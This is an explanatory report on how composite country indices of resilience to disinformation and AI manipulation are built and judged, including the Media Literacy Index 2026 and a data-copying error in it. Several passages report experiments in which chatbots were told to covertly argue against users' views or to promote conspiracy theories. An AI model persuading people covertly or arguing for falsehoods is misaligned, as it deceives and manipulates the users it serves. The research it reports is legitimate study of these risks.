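# Measuring how well societies resist AI-enabled manipulation: building and judging composite country indices

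## What a resilience index contains and how one is put together

A composite index combines several separate measurements into a single score for each country, using fixed rules. Statisticians build such indices for subjects that no one statistic can cover, such as industrial competitiveness, sustainable development and technological capacity. Since 2017, think tanks and university researchers have also built them to measure how well a country's population resists disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. Generative AI has widened this subject, because software can now write persuasive text in any quantity, argue with people one at a time, and produce synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered). A government or donor that wants to know which populations cope with this will naturally look for a ranking.

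An indicator is a single measured quantity in the index, such as a country's average score on a reading test. Compilers usually group indicators on the same theme into a pillar, such as education. Many indicators are proxies, which stand in for something the compiler has not measured directly. A compiler without data on how well adults recognise fabricated news stories may use schoolchildren's reading scores instead, assuming that the two are correlated. That is an empirical claim that may be false, and many of the problems with these indices come from assumptions like it.

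In such an index, resilience is a population's capacity to keep manipulation from distorting its beliefs and decisions while still learning from true information. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. Without the requirement to learn, a population that believed nothing would count as resilient, because it could not be deceived.

Published definitions of resilience vary. The Prague think tank AMO, in its *Disinformation Resilience Index in Central and Eastern Europe in 2024* (2024), quotes the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a "society's ability to understand, resist and recover from threats within the information space". Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, treat resilience as a property of whole societies. By their definition, disinformation reaches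 few citizens in a resilient country, and those it does reach are less inclined to support it or pass it on. Choo and Solis (2023), in *Standing Firm?*, define the resilience of a media system as the extent to which its consumers and producers can "responsibly identify and respond to" content under foreign influence. They do not count an autocracy as resilient if it keeps foreign propaganda out by closing its media, because they also want citizens to have rich and free information.

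Most users of these rankings must choose where to act. Choo and Solis work at AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. They built their index with USAID, the American foreign aid agency, so that the agency's staff could find the weak points in a country's media system and design programmes around them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists benchmarking, spotting trends, setting priorities and drawing public attention to an issue as uses for composites. They are very good at drawing attention because a ranking fits in a headline more easily than a table of fifty statistics.

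### The steps of construction

The *Handbook* is the usual manual for this work. Statisticians at the OECD wrote it together with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, at a time when a survey had already counted more than 160 composites. They set out ten steps:

1. **Theoretical framework:** define the concept and its parts, and from that what belongs in the index.
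2. **Data selection:** choose indicators for soundness, country coverage and relevance, with proxies where data are scarce.
3. **Missing data:** fill gaps by a stated method (imputation) and examine extreme values.
4. **Multivariate analysis:** study how the indicators vary together before settling the method.
5. **Normalisation:** bring all indicators onto a common scale.
6. **Weighting and aggregation:** decide how much each indicator counts, and combine them.
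7. **Robustness and sensitivity:** repeat the calculation with other defensible choices and see which scores move.
8. **Back to the data:** break the scores down again to show what drives them.
9. **Links to other variables:** compare the scores with other published measures.
10. **Presentation:** choose tables and charts with care, since the form affects how readers interpret the result.

The steps depend on one another. For example, a compiler who decides in step 1 that press freedom and schooling are both essential has a reason in step 6 to avoid a formula that lets a high mark in one make up for a low mark in the other. The OECD manual acknowledges that much remains a matter of judgement. It compares composites to mathematical models, whose construction owes more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules. It offers no advice on which theoretical framework to adopt,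 leaving that for specialists in the subject to debate. Good statistics in steps 3 to 7 therefore cannot make an index sound if its compilers never worked out what resilience consists of.

Some statisticians think that compilers should stop before step 6. The *Handbook* quotes Sharpe's 2004 account of two camps. The "aggregators" hold that a summary number can capture something real and that it gets the attention of journalists and, through them, of policymakers. The "non-aggregators" would publish only a well-chosen set of indicators, because they regard any set of weights as arbitrary. The *Handbook* does not take a side, but some of the drawbacks it lists support the non-aggregators. A composite can hide a serious failing in one area behind good marks elsewhere, and it can lead people to neglect whatever is hard to measure. The OECD has continued to use these steps for its own composites,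 but warns that users misinterpret such indices easily and often because they cannot see how the compilers arrived at the numbers.

### The Media Literacy Index 2026

*The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), from the Open Society Institute – Sofia, a policy institute in Bulgaria, is a useful example because it is recent and small, and its annex prints all the data. The institute has published the index since 2017, at first for 35 European countries and since 2022 for 41. Its author, Marin Lessenski, presents it as a measure of "predictors of media literacy", not necessarily of media literacy itself, and uses it to rank societies by their likely resilience to disinformation and related phenomena.

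The index has eight indicators in four pillars: media freedom (40% of the weight), education (45%), trust in others (10%) and e-participation (5%). The table gives each indicator's weight and the scaled scores of the highest- and lowest-ranked countries.

| Pillar | Indicator (origin of the data) | Weight | Denmark | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom | Freedom of the Press score (Freedom House) | 20% | 73 | 28 |
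| | Press Freedom Index (Reporters Without Borders) | 20% | 73 | 21 |
| Education | PISA reading (OECD) | 30% | 63 | 0 |
| | PISA science (OECD) | 5% | 61 | 0 |
| | PISA mathematics (OECD) | 5% | 64 | 0 |
| | Enrolment in tertiary education (World Bank) | 5% | 56 | 19 |
| Trust | Trust in others (World Values Survey) | 10% | 95 | 32 |
| E-participation | E-Participation Index (United Nations) | 5% | 78 | 42 |
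| **Overall score** | | 100% | **71** | **16** |

PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The E-Participation Index covers the use of information technology to let citizens communicate with each other and with officials.

The raw figures come in different units, and some run in opposite directions. The best score is 0 on the Freedom House scale but 100 on the Reporters Without Borders scale. The compilers therefore convert each figure to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is always better. Denmark's 489 points in PISA reading become 63, for example, and the annex's figure of 73.9 for its trust in others becomes 95. They then multiply each scaled score by its weight and add up the results. Denmark gets 29.2 points from media freedom, just under 28 from education, 9.5 from trust and 3.9 from e-participation. The total is 70.55, which rounds to the published 71. The same calculation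 gives Kosovo 16.05. Half of the gap between the two countries comes from education, and reading alone accounts for almost 19 points of the gap. Kosovo's scaled PISA scores are zero because its results were the lowest of any country in the data.

Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, followed by Norway with 70 and Estonia with 69. The lowest scores are Kosovo's 16, North Macedonia's and Albania's 19, Georgia's 20, and Bosnia and Herzegovina's 24. The institute groups the countries into five clusters with similar profiles. The top cluster has eight countries, all in north-western Europe except Switzerland and Estonia, while most countries in the bottom two clusters are in south-eastern Europe. Most scores have changed little since the 2023 edition. Montenegro's rose the most, by 12 points, though the institute wonders whether this was a one-time improvement.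 An expanded edition adds six countries from outside Europe. Canada (66) and Australia (64) join the top cluster, Japan and South Korea (60 each) and the United States (59) are in the second, and Israel (43) is in the third.

The order of the top four countries deserves no weight. The Open Society Institute – Sofia reports that fractions of a point separate them and that Finland, first since 2017, has slipped to second place behind Denmark. But the printed scores and weights give Ireland 71.05, the Netherlands 71.0, Finland 70.7 and Denmark 70.55, which would put Denmark last of the four. The annex prints only whole numbers, so this calculation cannot settle who leads. However, every group of countries with equal points in the 41-country table is in alphabetical order, from the four at the top down to Albania and North Macedonia, and so is every tie in the 2023 ranking. Someone probably sorted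 the countries by rounded score, in which case Finland fell to second only because its name comes after Denmark's in the alphabet.

Lessenski briefly explains his choice of indicators. He says that weak or controlled media let false stories circulate, and that distrust accompanies conspiracy thinking. He also says that educated people are more likely to think critically, and cites a study by the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen, who found that they are less likely to support conspiracy theories because they feel more in control of their lives and are less drawn to simple solutions. But he spends a page cautioning that there is "no simple causality" between education and susceptibility to falsehood, since people at every level of education seek out claims that fit what they already believe.

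People who cite the ranking tend to leave out those cautions. On 1 October 2024 a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the European media literacy index "measures a country's resilience to disinformation", then named the top three countries (transcript at openparliament.ca, 2024). The institute itself claims only to measure some conditions that it expects to go with resilience, and no one in any of the 41 countries took a media literacy test for the index.

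None of the eight indicators measures anything about AI. The 2026 report discusses generative AI only as background, where Lessenski writes that it multiplies the problems social media had already caused. Portugal's score would not have changed if everyone there had learned since 2023 to recognise a cloned voice, or if its voters had begun to take political advice from a manipulative chatbot.

For an 18-page policy brief, the report covers a fair amount of the *Handbook*'s list. It gives reasons for its indicators, states the weights, mentions that the compilers imputed missing values, prints raw and scaled data, and compares the scores with two opinion surveys. It does not test how much the ranking depends on the choice of method (step 7), but outsiders can do so because the data are public.

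### Other designs

Compilers who start from a different idea of resilience choose different inputs, and some produce no ranking. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst drew on the research literature to identify seven political, media and economic conditions that should weaken a country's resistance to online disinformation. These include a polarised society, populist communication, low trust in the news, weak public service broadcasting and audiences so fragmented that a correction never reaches the people who saw the falsehood. They found an indicator for each condition, collected data for 18 Western democracies and ran a cluster analysis, which sorted the countries into three groups without ranking them. Only one group, which includes the Northern European countries, looked resilient. The other two include the polarised countries of Southern Europe and the United States. Humprecht and colleagues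 argued that these conditions are linked to resilience, and the link was tested later.

Their result for the United States contrasts with its 59 points in the expanded Media Literacy Index, which put it level with the Czech Republic and in the second-best of five clusters. The inputs explain much of the difference. American pupils read well, scoring 504 points in PISA against Denmark's 489, and reading makes up 30% of the Media Literacy Index. That index also leaves out polarisation and populism, which count against the United States in their framework.

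A second family of indices relies on expert opinion. One is the Disinformation Resilience Index, which covers Central and Eastern Europe and grew out of concern about Russian influence. For the first edition, a group of institutes assessed 14 countries on the population's exposure to Kremlin-backed media, the quality of systemic responses and vulnerability to digital warfare, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). Later editions take their scores from online surveys of experts. AMO's *Disinformation Resilience Index in Central and Eastern Europe in 2021* used at least 12 replies per country, and the 2024 edition used at least 10, according to the EAST Center. For the country chapters, researchers also did desk research and interviewed media experts, officials and heads of non-governmental organisations, according to AMO. The Adapt Institute offers the *Disinformation Resilience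 Index 2024* to policymakers, researchers and civil society groups in the region.

Experts can judge things for which no statistics exist, such as whether a ministry reacts quickly to a false rumour, which is an advantage over PISA scores. But a country's result may depend on the opinions of ten people. The compilers also changed the method in 2021 and 2024, so a rise or fall between editions may reflect the new method as much as any change in the country.

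AidData's index is the most elaborate of these designs. It covers 17 formerly communist countries outside the European Union for each year from 2010 to 2020, using 54 indicators. Choo and Solis divide a media system into three components: the people who consume content, the journalists and firms that produce it, and the institutions around both. They split these into nine domains and 29 elements, then looked for data on each element, but found none for four of them. About 91% of the country-year observations for the rest were complete, and they estimated the missing values. The score is a plain average at every level, from indicators up to the three components, because they saw "no obvious theoretical or statistical reason" to weight one component more than another.

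Georgia comes first in this index, with an average of 67 out of 100 over the eleven years, but it came last of 41 countries in the 2023 Media Literacy Index. Nine countries appear in both indices, and Georgia ranks first among them in one and last in the other, so the choice of comparison countries cannot explain the difference. The indices cover different periods, which may matter, and they also measure different things. Choo and Solis found that Georgia had one of the highest scores for content producers, a component that makes up a third of their index, and a rather low score for content consumers. The Media Literacy Index has no direct equivalent of the producers component and gives its largest single weight to schoolchildren's reading scores, where Georgia has 12 points out of 100 in the 2026 edition. Both indices have "resilience" in their stated aims, yet someone using them to decide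 which countries in the region need help against manipulation would reach opposite conclusions about Georgia.

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, has recently sided with the non-aggregators. The Council of Europe's *RESIST* is a method for assessing resilience to disinformation that produces no overall score and no ranking. It has three tiers:

- **Context:** statistical proxies such as PISA results, ratings of media pluralism and survey answers about exposure to disinformation.
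- **Institutions:** a questionnaire in which national authorities record the laws, strategies and budgets they have in place.
- **Practice:** a questionnaire in which civil society groups describe how those arrangements work.

Analysts score each tier from 1 to 5 and compare the scores. If a ministry reports a strong media literacy strategy but teachers don't know about it, the scores will show a gap that an average would hide. The Council of Europe gives another reason not to rank countries, which is that those most exposed to foreign influence campaigns may face more disinformation through no fault of their own. It says comparisons should help countries learn from each other.

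This design uses a questionnaire in which authorities report whether the school curriculum covers the risks of AI and whether teacher training includes modules on deepfakes, realistic AI forgeries of a person's face or voice. Their answers show what a government has set up, but not whether pupils or adults can recognise a deepfake afterwards.

*Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis, Chan and twelve others, 2026) compares ten published indices and is the broadest look at the field so far. The report is for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich, which set up a *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment* to evaluate existing indices and propose a common framework. Esser co-wrote the 2020 framework for 18 democracies and Solis co-wrote the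 AidData index, which makes their reservations more telling.

Their typology of existing measures is based on two concepts, vulnerability (the conditions that amplify false political information) and resilience (the conditions that limit it). They found that most indices measure these through proxies, which may be structural, perceptual or behavioural. In the examples above, a country's press freedom rating is structural, since it describes the setting in which people get their news. Survey answers about trusting others are perceptual, and so are the expert judgements in the Central European index. The figure for how many young people volunteer, which the Council of Europe includes, is behavioural. None of these proxies directly measures whether people believe the false claims they encounter.

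For this reason Esser and colleagues advise readers to treat the scores as "comparative diagnostics rather than estimates of disinformation prevalence". Read this way, Kosovo's score of 16 is a sign that several conditions associated with resilience are weaker there than in Denmark, which scores 71, and a reason to find out which ones. It does not show how much false material circulates in Kosovo or how many Kosovars believe it, and the two scores do not mean that Danes are four times as hard to fool. Esser and colleagues also note that the ten indices differ in their theoretical assumptions, in their methods and in the parts of the information environment they emphasise, so they warn against generalising from any one ranking and recommend consulting several complementary measures. A reader who did this for Georgia or the United States would find that the indices disagree and that the disagreement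 needs explaining.

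## Deciding which outcome the index should track

Georgia can come first in one resilience index and last in another, and the scores alone can't show which ranking is right. To decide between them, the compilers would have to agree on an outcome, meaning something bad that happens less often or does less damage in a resilient country.

An analyst who has defined resilience still has to choose an outcome to count, such as false beliefs, stolen savings or altered votes, to see whether a population meets the definition. She can then test each proposed indicator by checking whether countries that do well on it also do well on the outcome. An analyst who starts with the indicators has no such test and tends to end up with whatever data other people have already collected.

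People who study disinformation campaigns face the same difficulty. In *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, compared six frameworks for assessing such campaigns. Some emphasise reach (how many people saw the material), while others focus more on harm (what it did to them). Most also fail to distinguish clearly between "effective" impact, a real change in attitudes or actions, and "potential" impact, which analysts infer from views and shares.

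EU DisinfoLab's Impact-Risk Index, a composite that rates single hoaxes, gives heavy weight to reach. In the version that Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) updated to take account of AI, a hoax gets the top mark for exposure once it passes a million views. It gets further marks for shares, for the number of platforms and languages, and for photorealistic AI images. None of the eight indicators measures whether anyone believed the hoax. That is defensible for an analyst who must quickly decide which rumour to look at first, but a country index built the same way would give a poor mark to a population that saw many hoaxes and believed none of them.

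### Five candidate outcomes

One option is to measure how far attitudes shift under a standard test. Researchers in each country have a sample of adults talk to the same chatbot, which argues for the same position, and compare their answers with those of a control group. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the conversation, which ordinary population statistics don't allow. But the result is specific to the chatbot, the topic and when attitudes are measured. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a 2024 model argue to Americans that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support for such policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale straight after the conversation, and 0.206 points of the rise remained five weeks later. A compiler has to decide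 which of these figures the index should track.

False beliefs held by the population are closer to what most people mean by being misled. A survey can measure them cheaply every year, whatever their source, but they may come from a television channel or a grandparent rather than a chatbot. If the survey contains only false statements, people who doubt everything will also score very well. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having 1,147 UK residents rate both true and false statements before and after looking into political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Agreement with the true statements rose and agreement with the false ones fell, by nearly the same amounts in both groups. The fall alone could have reflected general doubt rather than better knowledge.

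Holding a belief also differs from spreading it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Most of the chatbots changed private beliefs in both directions, but only conversations against the theory had much effect on posting, cutting the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points.

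An index could track money lost to AI-assisted fraud, such as calls that use a cloned voice. The harm is clear and can be measured in money, and nobody has to judge which political opinions are distorted. But police records are incomplete, because some victims never report the fraud and those who do may not know that the voice was synthetic. A country with diligent police could therefore look worse than one where nobody keeps count. Losses also depend on how much money people have, how easily banks let them send it and which languages the criminals use. A compiler could allow for wealth by using the share of adults who lost money, but the other differences are harder to remove. The results also may not carry over to politics, since a person who hangs up on a caller posing as their grandson may still believe a false news story.

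Distorted votes are probably the outcome that governments fear most, but official results don't show how people would have voted without the manipulation. Asking voters doesn't help much, because they may not notice successful manipulation. After the UK election of July 2024, 60% of those who had used chatbots for political information told Luettgau and colleagues that it had not influenced their voting intentions. An index that tracked distorted votes would also count the effects of honest mistakes. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. A voter who misses a deadline for that reason loses her vote although nobody tried to manipulate her. The effect of manipulation on votes may also be too small to rank countries by. Simon argues in *AI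 is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shape election results much in the near future.

Simon is more worried about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. A related outcome is loss of trust in genuine material, as when people dismiss a real recording as a fake. Other measures can miss this harm, because a forger may do damage without convincing anyone of a particular claim. But more trust is not always better. People may be right to distrust the evening news where the government writes it, and trust can rise for bad reasons. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory, but by only 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. A compiler who picks this outcome should measure trust in specific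 items known to be genuine, with forgeries mixed in.

The best headline outcome for an index about belief manipulation is probably how much beliefs shift under a standard test, because researchers can measure this the same way everywhere and say what caused it. Fraud losses and election incidents are more useful later, for checking the finished index. The test still leaves a large gap, because it measures the shift only among people who have the conversation, and many people in any country never will.

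### Exposure, susceptibility and recovery

Chen and colleagues borrow from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion takes two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. In an index, the receiving step corresponds to exposure, which is the share of people who meet a manipulation attempt in a given period, and how often. The accepting step corresponds to susceptibility, which is how far a person's belief or behaviour shifts, given that they meet one. As a first approximation:

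**population shift = share exposed × shift per exposed person**

Researchers often state shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations takes someone from the exact middle of the population to a point beyond about 64% of it. The countries and figures in this example are invented:

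| Invented country | Adults who have a persuasive conversation | Shift per exposed adult (standard deviations) | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| B | 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Opinion shifts more than three times as far in A as in B, because five times as many people in A have the conversation. A test of susceptibility would still rank B as the less resilient country, because people there are easier to persuade.

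Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, describes a calculation of this kind with real data. She and her colleagues combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. Posts flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged material that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the total effect, so an index of susceptibility to outright falsehoods would have missed nearly all of it. One such article, a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million users. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that was over six times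 the views of all the flagged content together.

The formula assumes that people exposed to manipulation respond like the people in the trial, but they may not. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their experiments, participants who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If frequent users also have most of the political conversations, a trial on a cross-section of adults will overstate the shift per exposed person. Averaging can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If one campaign moves some people to the left and another moves as many people equally far to the right, the average shift is zero even though all of them moved. Analysts should therefore measure movement towards each persuader's goal.

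Exposure is no easier to measure. In a survey of 2,499 eligible UK voters just after the 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 13% had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs, but only 9% counted chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks. Company records of actual use give very different figures depending on the definition and the date. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that only about half a percent of such conversations were about politics, presumably on a narrower definition, with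 a rise of about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was roughly ten times what it had been some weeks earlier, so a compiler who sampled only a quiet week would miss the rise. The formula needs shares of people, but these are shares of conversations, which a few talkative users can inflate. Most of the users were looking things up. The figures show opportunities for manipulation, but someone would still have to find out how often a chatbot or its owner used these opportunities.

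Recovery covers what happens after the shift. Some of the shift fades, as in the tuition experiment, and some ends when people learn that they were wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested correction after a chatbot without safeguards had raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. They told participants about the deception and used another chatbot to rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

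These conditions favoured the correction, which came at once, reached everyone and addressed exactly the claims each person had heard. In a real country, a correction also has to reach the people who heard the claims. Recovery can even reverse the order of the two invented countries. If broadcasters and fact-checkers undo 80% of the shift in A within a year and none of it in B, the remaining shift is 0.0036 in A and 0.005 in B.

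### A field experiment on covert persuasion

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the topic has to come up by itself. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms for eight weeks:

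- **Stealth (1,422 people):** the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the same chatbot without the instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people):** the chatbot without the instruction for eight weeks, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. People in the other arms chatted about autumn at that point.

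Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth arm to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the news digest and suggested topics to the home page in all three arms, and the share reached 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the stealth arm.

Among the 2,566 people who answered the final survey, those in the stealth arm had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. On that measure, the stealth arm shifted by 1 percentage point, which could easily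 be chance, and the single conversation shifted people by 21 points.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the stealth arm raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives the effect on the people reached, which the researchers put at 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of 0.36. A compiler who took the 0.36 from a survey experiment and multiplied it by the 51% exposure would have predicted a population shift of 0.18, more than five times the measured shift.

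The likely reason is that the two encounters were very different. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, usually in the middle of another subject, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Having more stealth conversations did not increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. The formula therefore works only if the exposure and shift figures describe the same kind of encounter.

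Participants in the stealth arm were also more likely to rate the service as biased and as trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Spotting a manipulative source and leaving it is a form of resilience, but an index based only on attitudes would not measure it.

The experiment covered only one issue, which the researchers chose because few Americans have settled views on it. They would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue. The participants were American voters, three-quarters of them Californian, and were more Democratic and politically engaged than the electorate in their states. They earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so they may have talked to the chatbot more than they otherwise would. These features probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. But the hidden instruction was restrained, the models had no special training in persuasion,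 and participants knew that the study might expose them to it. A less discreet company or government might achieve more. The researchers dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so how long either effect lasted is unknown.

Even with these limits, the result is a serious problem for any index that uses survey experiments alone. Such an index would rank countries by how people respond when they are assigned to talk with a persuasive chatbot. This is useful to know, and will matter more if people begin to seek out such conversations, but it is a poor predictor of how far a population's views will move. If exposure varies more between countries than susceptibility does, the ranking could easily be wrong, as with A and B. The compiler needs a measure of exposure for every country and a test that resembles what people there encounter.

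### Why immunity to persuasion is the wrong target

An index that counts every shift in a standard persuasion test as a failure would penalise people for learning. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had American adults describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then talk to a chatbot that argued against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the standard version of this conversation cut belief by 10.9 and 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, belief moved by only 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated subject.

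The researchers varied the conversation to find out why it worked. Belief fell by about as much when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they roughly halved the length of its replies, and when they told it to inform rather than persuade. Their samples may have been too small to detect modest differences between these versions. But when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. Evidence seems to account for most of the effect, so a population whose beliefs did not change in this test would be one that ignores good evidence.

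False evidence can also persuade people. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a chatbot raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger. A single score for how far people move would combine these two effects, although one is a harm and the other a benefit.

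The remedy is to test how far people move towards true claims as well as false ones. Suppose that a dishonest chatbot moves people in an invented country C by 4 points towards a false claim, and an honest one moves them by 4 points towards a true claim. In country D, the figures are 8 and 16. C scores far better on a scale of immunity. But if people meet honest and dishonest arguments equally often, beliefs will become more accurate in D but not in C. A hostile campaign could still exploit D's weakness, which is a reason to publish both figures as well as the difference between them.

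The compiler must also use the same chatbot, with the same settings, in every country. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to use only accurate arguments, its ability to increase belief in conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. These differences came from the chatbots rather than the participants, so a country whose people happen to use such chatbots may be misled less without being any more resilient.

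An index should score whether people end up closer to the truth, whatever the quality of the individual claims they heard. Fact-checking a chatbot's statements does not show whether it misled anyone, because a chatbot can arrange true facts so that they suggest a false conclusion. In the first experiment, belief in a conspiracy rose by 10.7 points even among the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted it. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes a pessimistic view in which each political side finds its own facts and invents them where none exist, though he doubts that facts will lose all their value.

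Scoring of this kind needs questions with known answers. The question of whether to adopt universal basic income has no known answer, and someone who changes her mind about it after an open conversation may have heard a good argument. The stealth arm was manipulative because of its hidden instruction, which an attitude score cannot measure. For the main outcome, a compiler would do better to use checkable claims and measure how far manipulation moves adults away from the truth over a year, after any corrections. The compiler would report adults' response to honest evidence alongside this measure.

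## Choosing indicators and checking what they stand for

No one has yet measured, in dozens of countries, how far manipulation moves adults away from the truth. A compiler who wants to rank countries on that outcome has to start with proxies, and other people collected most of the available ones for other purposes. Five questions help to sort out which are worth having:

- Does it cover the right people? An index about elections needs data on voters, including those who left school fifty years ago.
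- Is it current? A rating that predates a change of government or a new technology may no longer describe the country.
- Does it measure the capacity, or only national wealth? Rich countries do well on most social statistics. If a proxy ranks countries in nearly the same order as income per head, it adds little that income figures don't already show.
- Does it mean the same thing in each country? People in two countries may understand a survey question differently, and two ministries may count students differently.
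- Could it move without resilience moving? If a government can raise the figure by redesigning a website, a higher score is weak evidence of anything else.

Anyone can examine these questions for the Media Literacy Index 2026 using the raw figures in its annex. But some of those figures are wrong, so the first step is to compare them with their sources.

### A copying error in the PISA scores

The annex gives Montenegro 459 points in PISA reading, but the reading table in the OECD's *PISA 2022* (2023) gives it 405. The 459 is the Netherlands' score. The annex gives the Netherlands 501, which is New Zealand's score, and five neighbouring rows also give another country's score. The other subjects have the same error. In mathematics, for example, the annex gives the Netherlands 479, which is the OECD's figure for New Zealand, instead of 493.

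The likely cause is Luxembourg's absence from the 2022 tables. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg PISA Results Show Decline in Reading, Maths, Science* (2026) compares the country's latest results with those of 2018, which is consistent with that absence. Someone probably pasted an alphabetical list without Luxembourg into a table that had a row for it. The countries after it then each moved up one row, until New Zealand's scores filled the gap before North Macedonia.

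| Country | Reading score in the annex | Whose score it is | Own score in 2022 | Index 2023 | Index 2026, published | Index 2026, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 445 | Malta | none | 53 | 52 | – |
| Malta | 411 | Moldova | 445 | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Moldova | 405 | Montenegro | 411 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Montenegro | 459 | Netherlands | 405 | 32 | 44 | 33 |
| Netherlands | 501 | New Zealand | 459 | 64 | 71 | 65 |

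The last column shows the results with the scaled PISA values returned to the countries they belong to and nothing else changed. These results are approximate because the annex gives only whole numbers and correct data would slightly change the scaling for every country. The Netherlands falls from joint first to eighth. Montenegro drops from 26th to about 33rd, its 2023 rank, and its 12-point rise, the largest in the index, shrinks to about one point. Malta's five-point fall becomes a small rise.

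The error has already reached the public. The Centre for Civic Education's *Montenegro Advances in Media Literacy Index, but Still Below the European Average* (2026) reported that Montenegro had achieved its best result since the index began, though it described the progress as far from sufficient. Compilers will catch most mistakes of this kind if they check the source data behind the largest changes before publishing.

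### School tests and student numbers

The case for PISA reading, which has 30% of the weight, is reasonable. The test measures performance on comparable tasks in every country, and the OECD describes reading skills as essential for finding, evaluating and reflecting on information. But it covers only 15-year-olds. The pupils who took the 2022 test are now about 19 and nearly all old enough to vote, but they are a small part of the electorate. We can infer very little from their scores about pensioners who went to school under a different curriculum or political system.

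PISA scores also partly reflect national wealth. According to the OECD's *How did countries perform in PISA?*, 31% of the variation in pupils' mathematics scores in 2022 lay between education systems, but among OECD members only 12% did. The OECD thinks this is probably because its members have similar economic and social conditions. Education policies differ too, so wealth doesn't explain all of the 31%. But if an index compares Kosovo with Switzerland, its PISA scores will reflect a good deal of economic difference, and a compiler should check how much of the ranking remains after adjusting for income.

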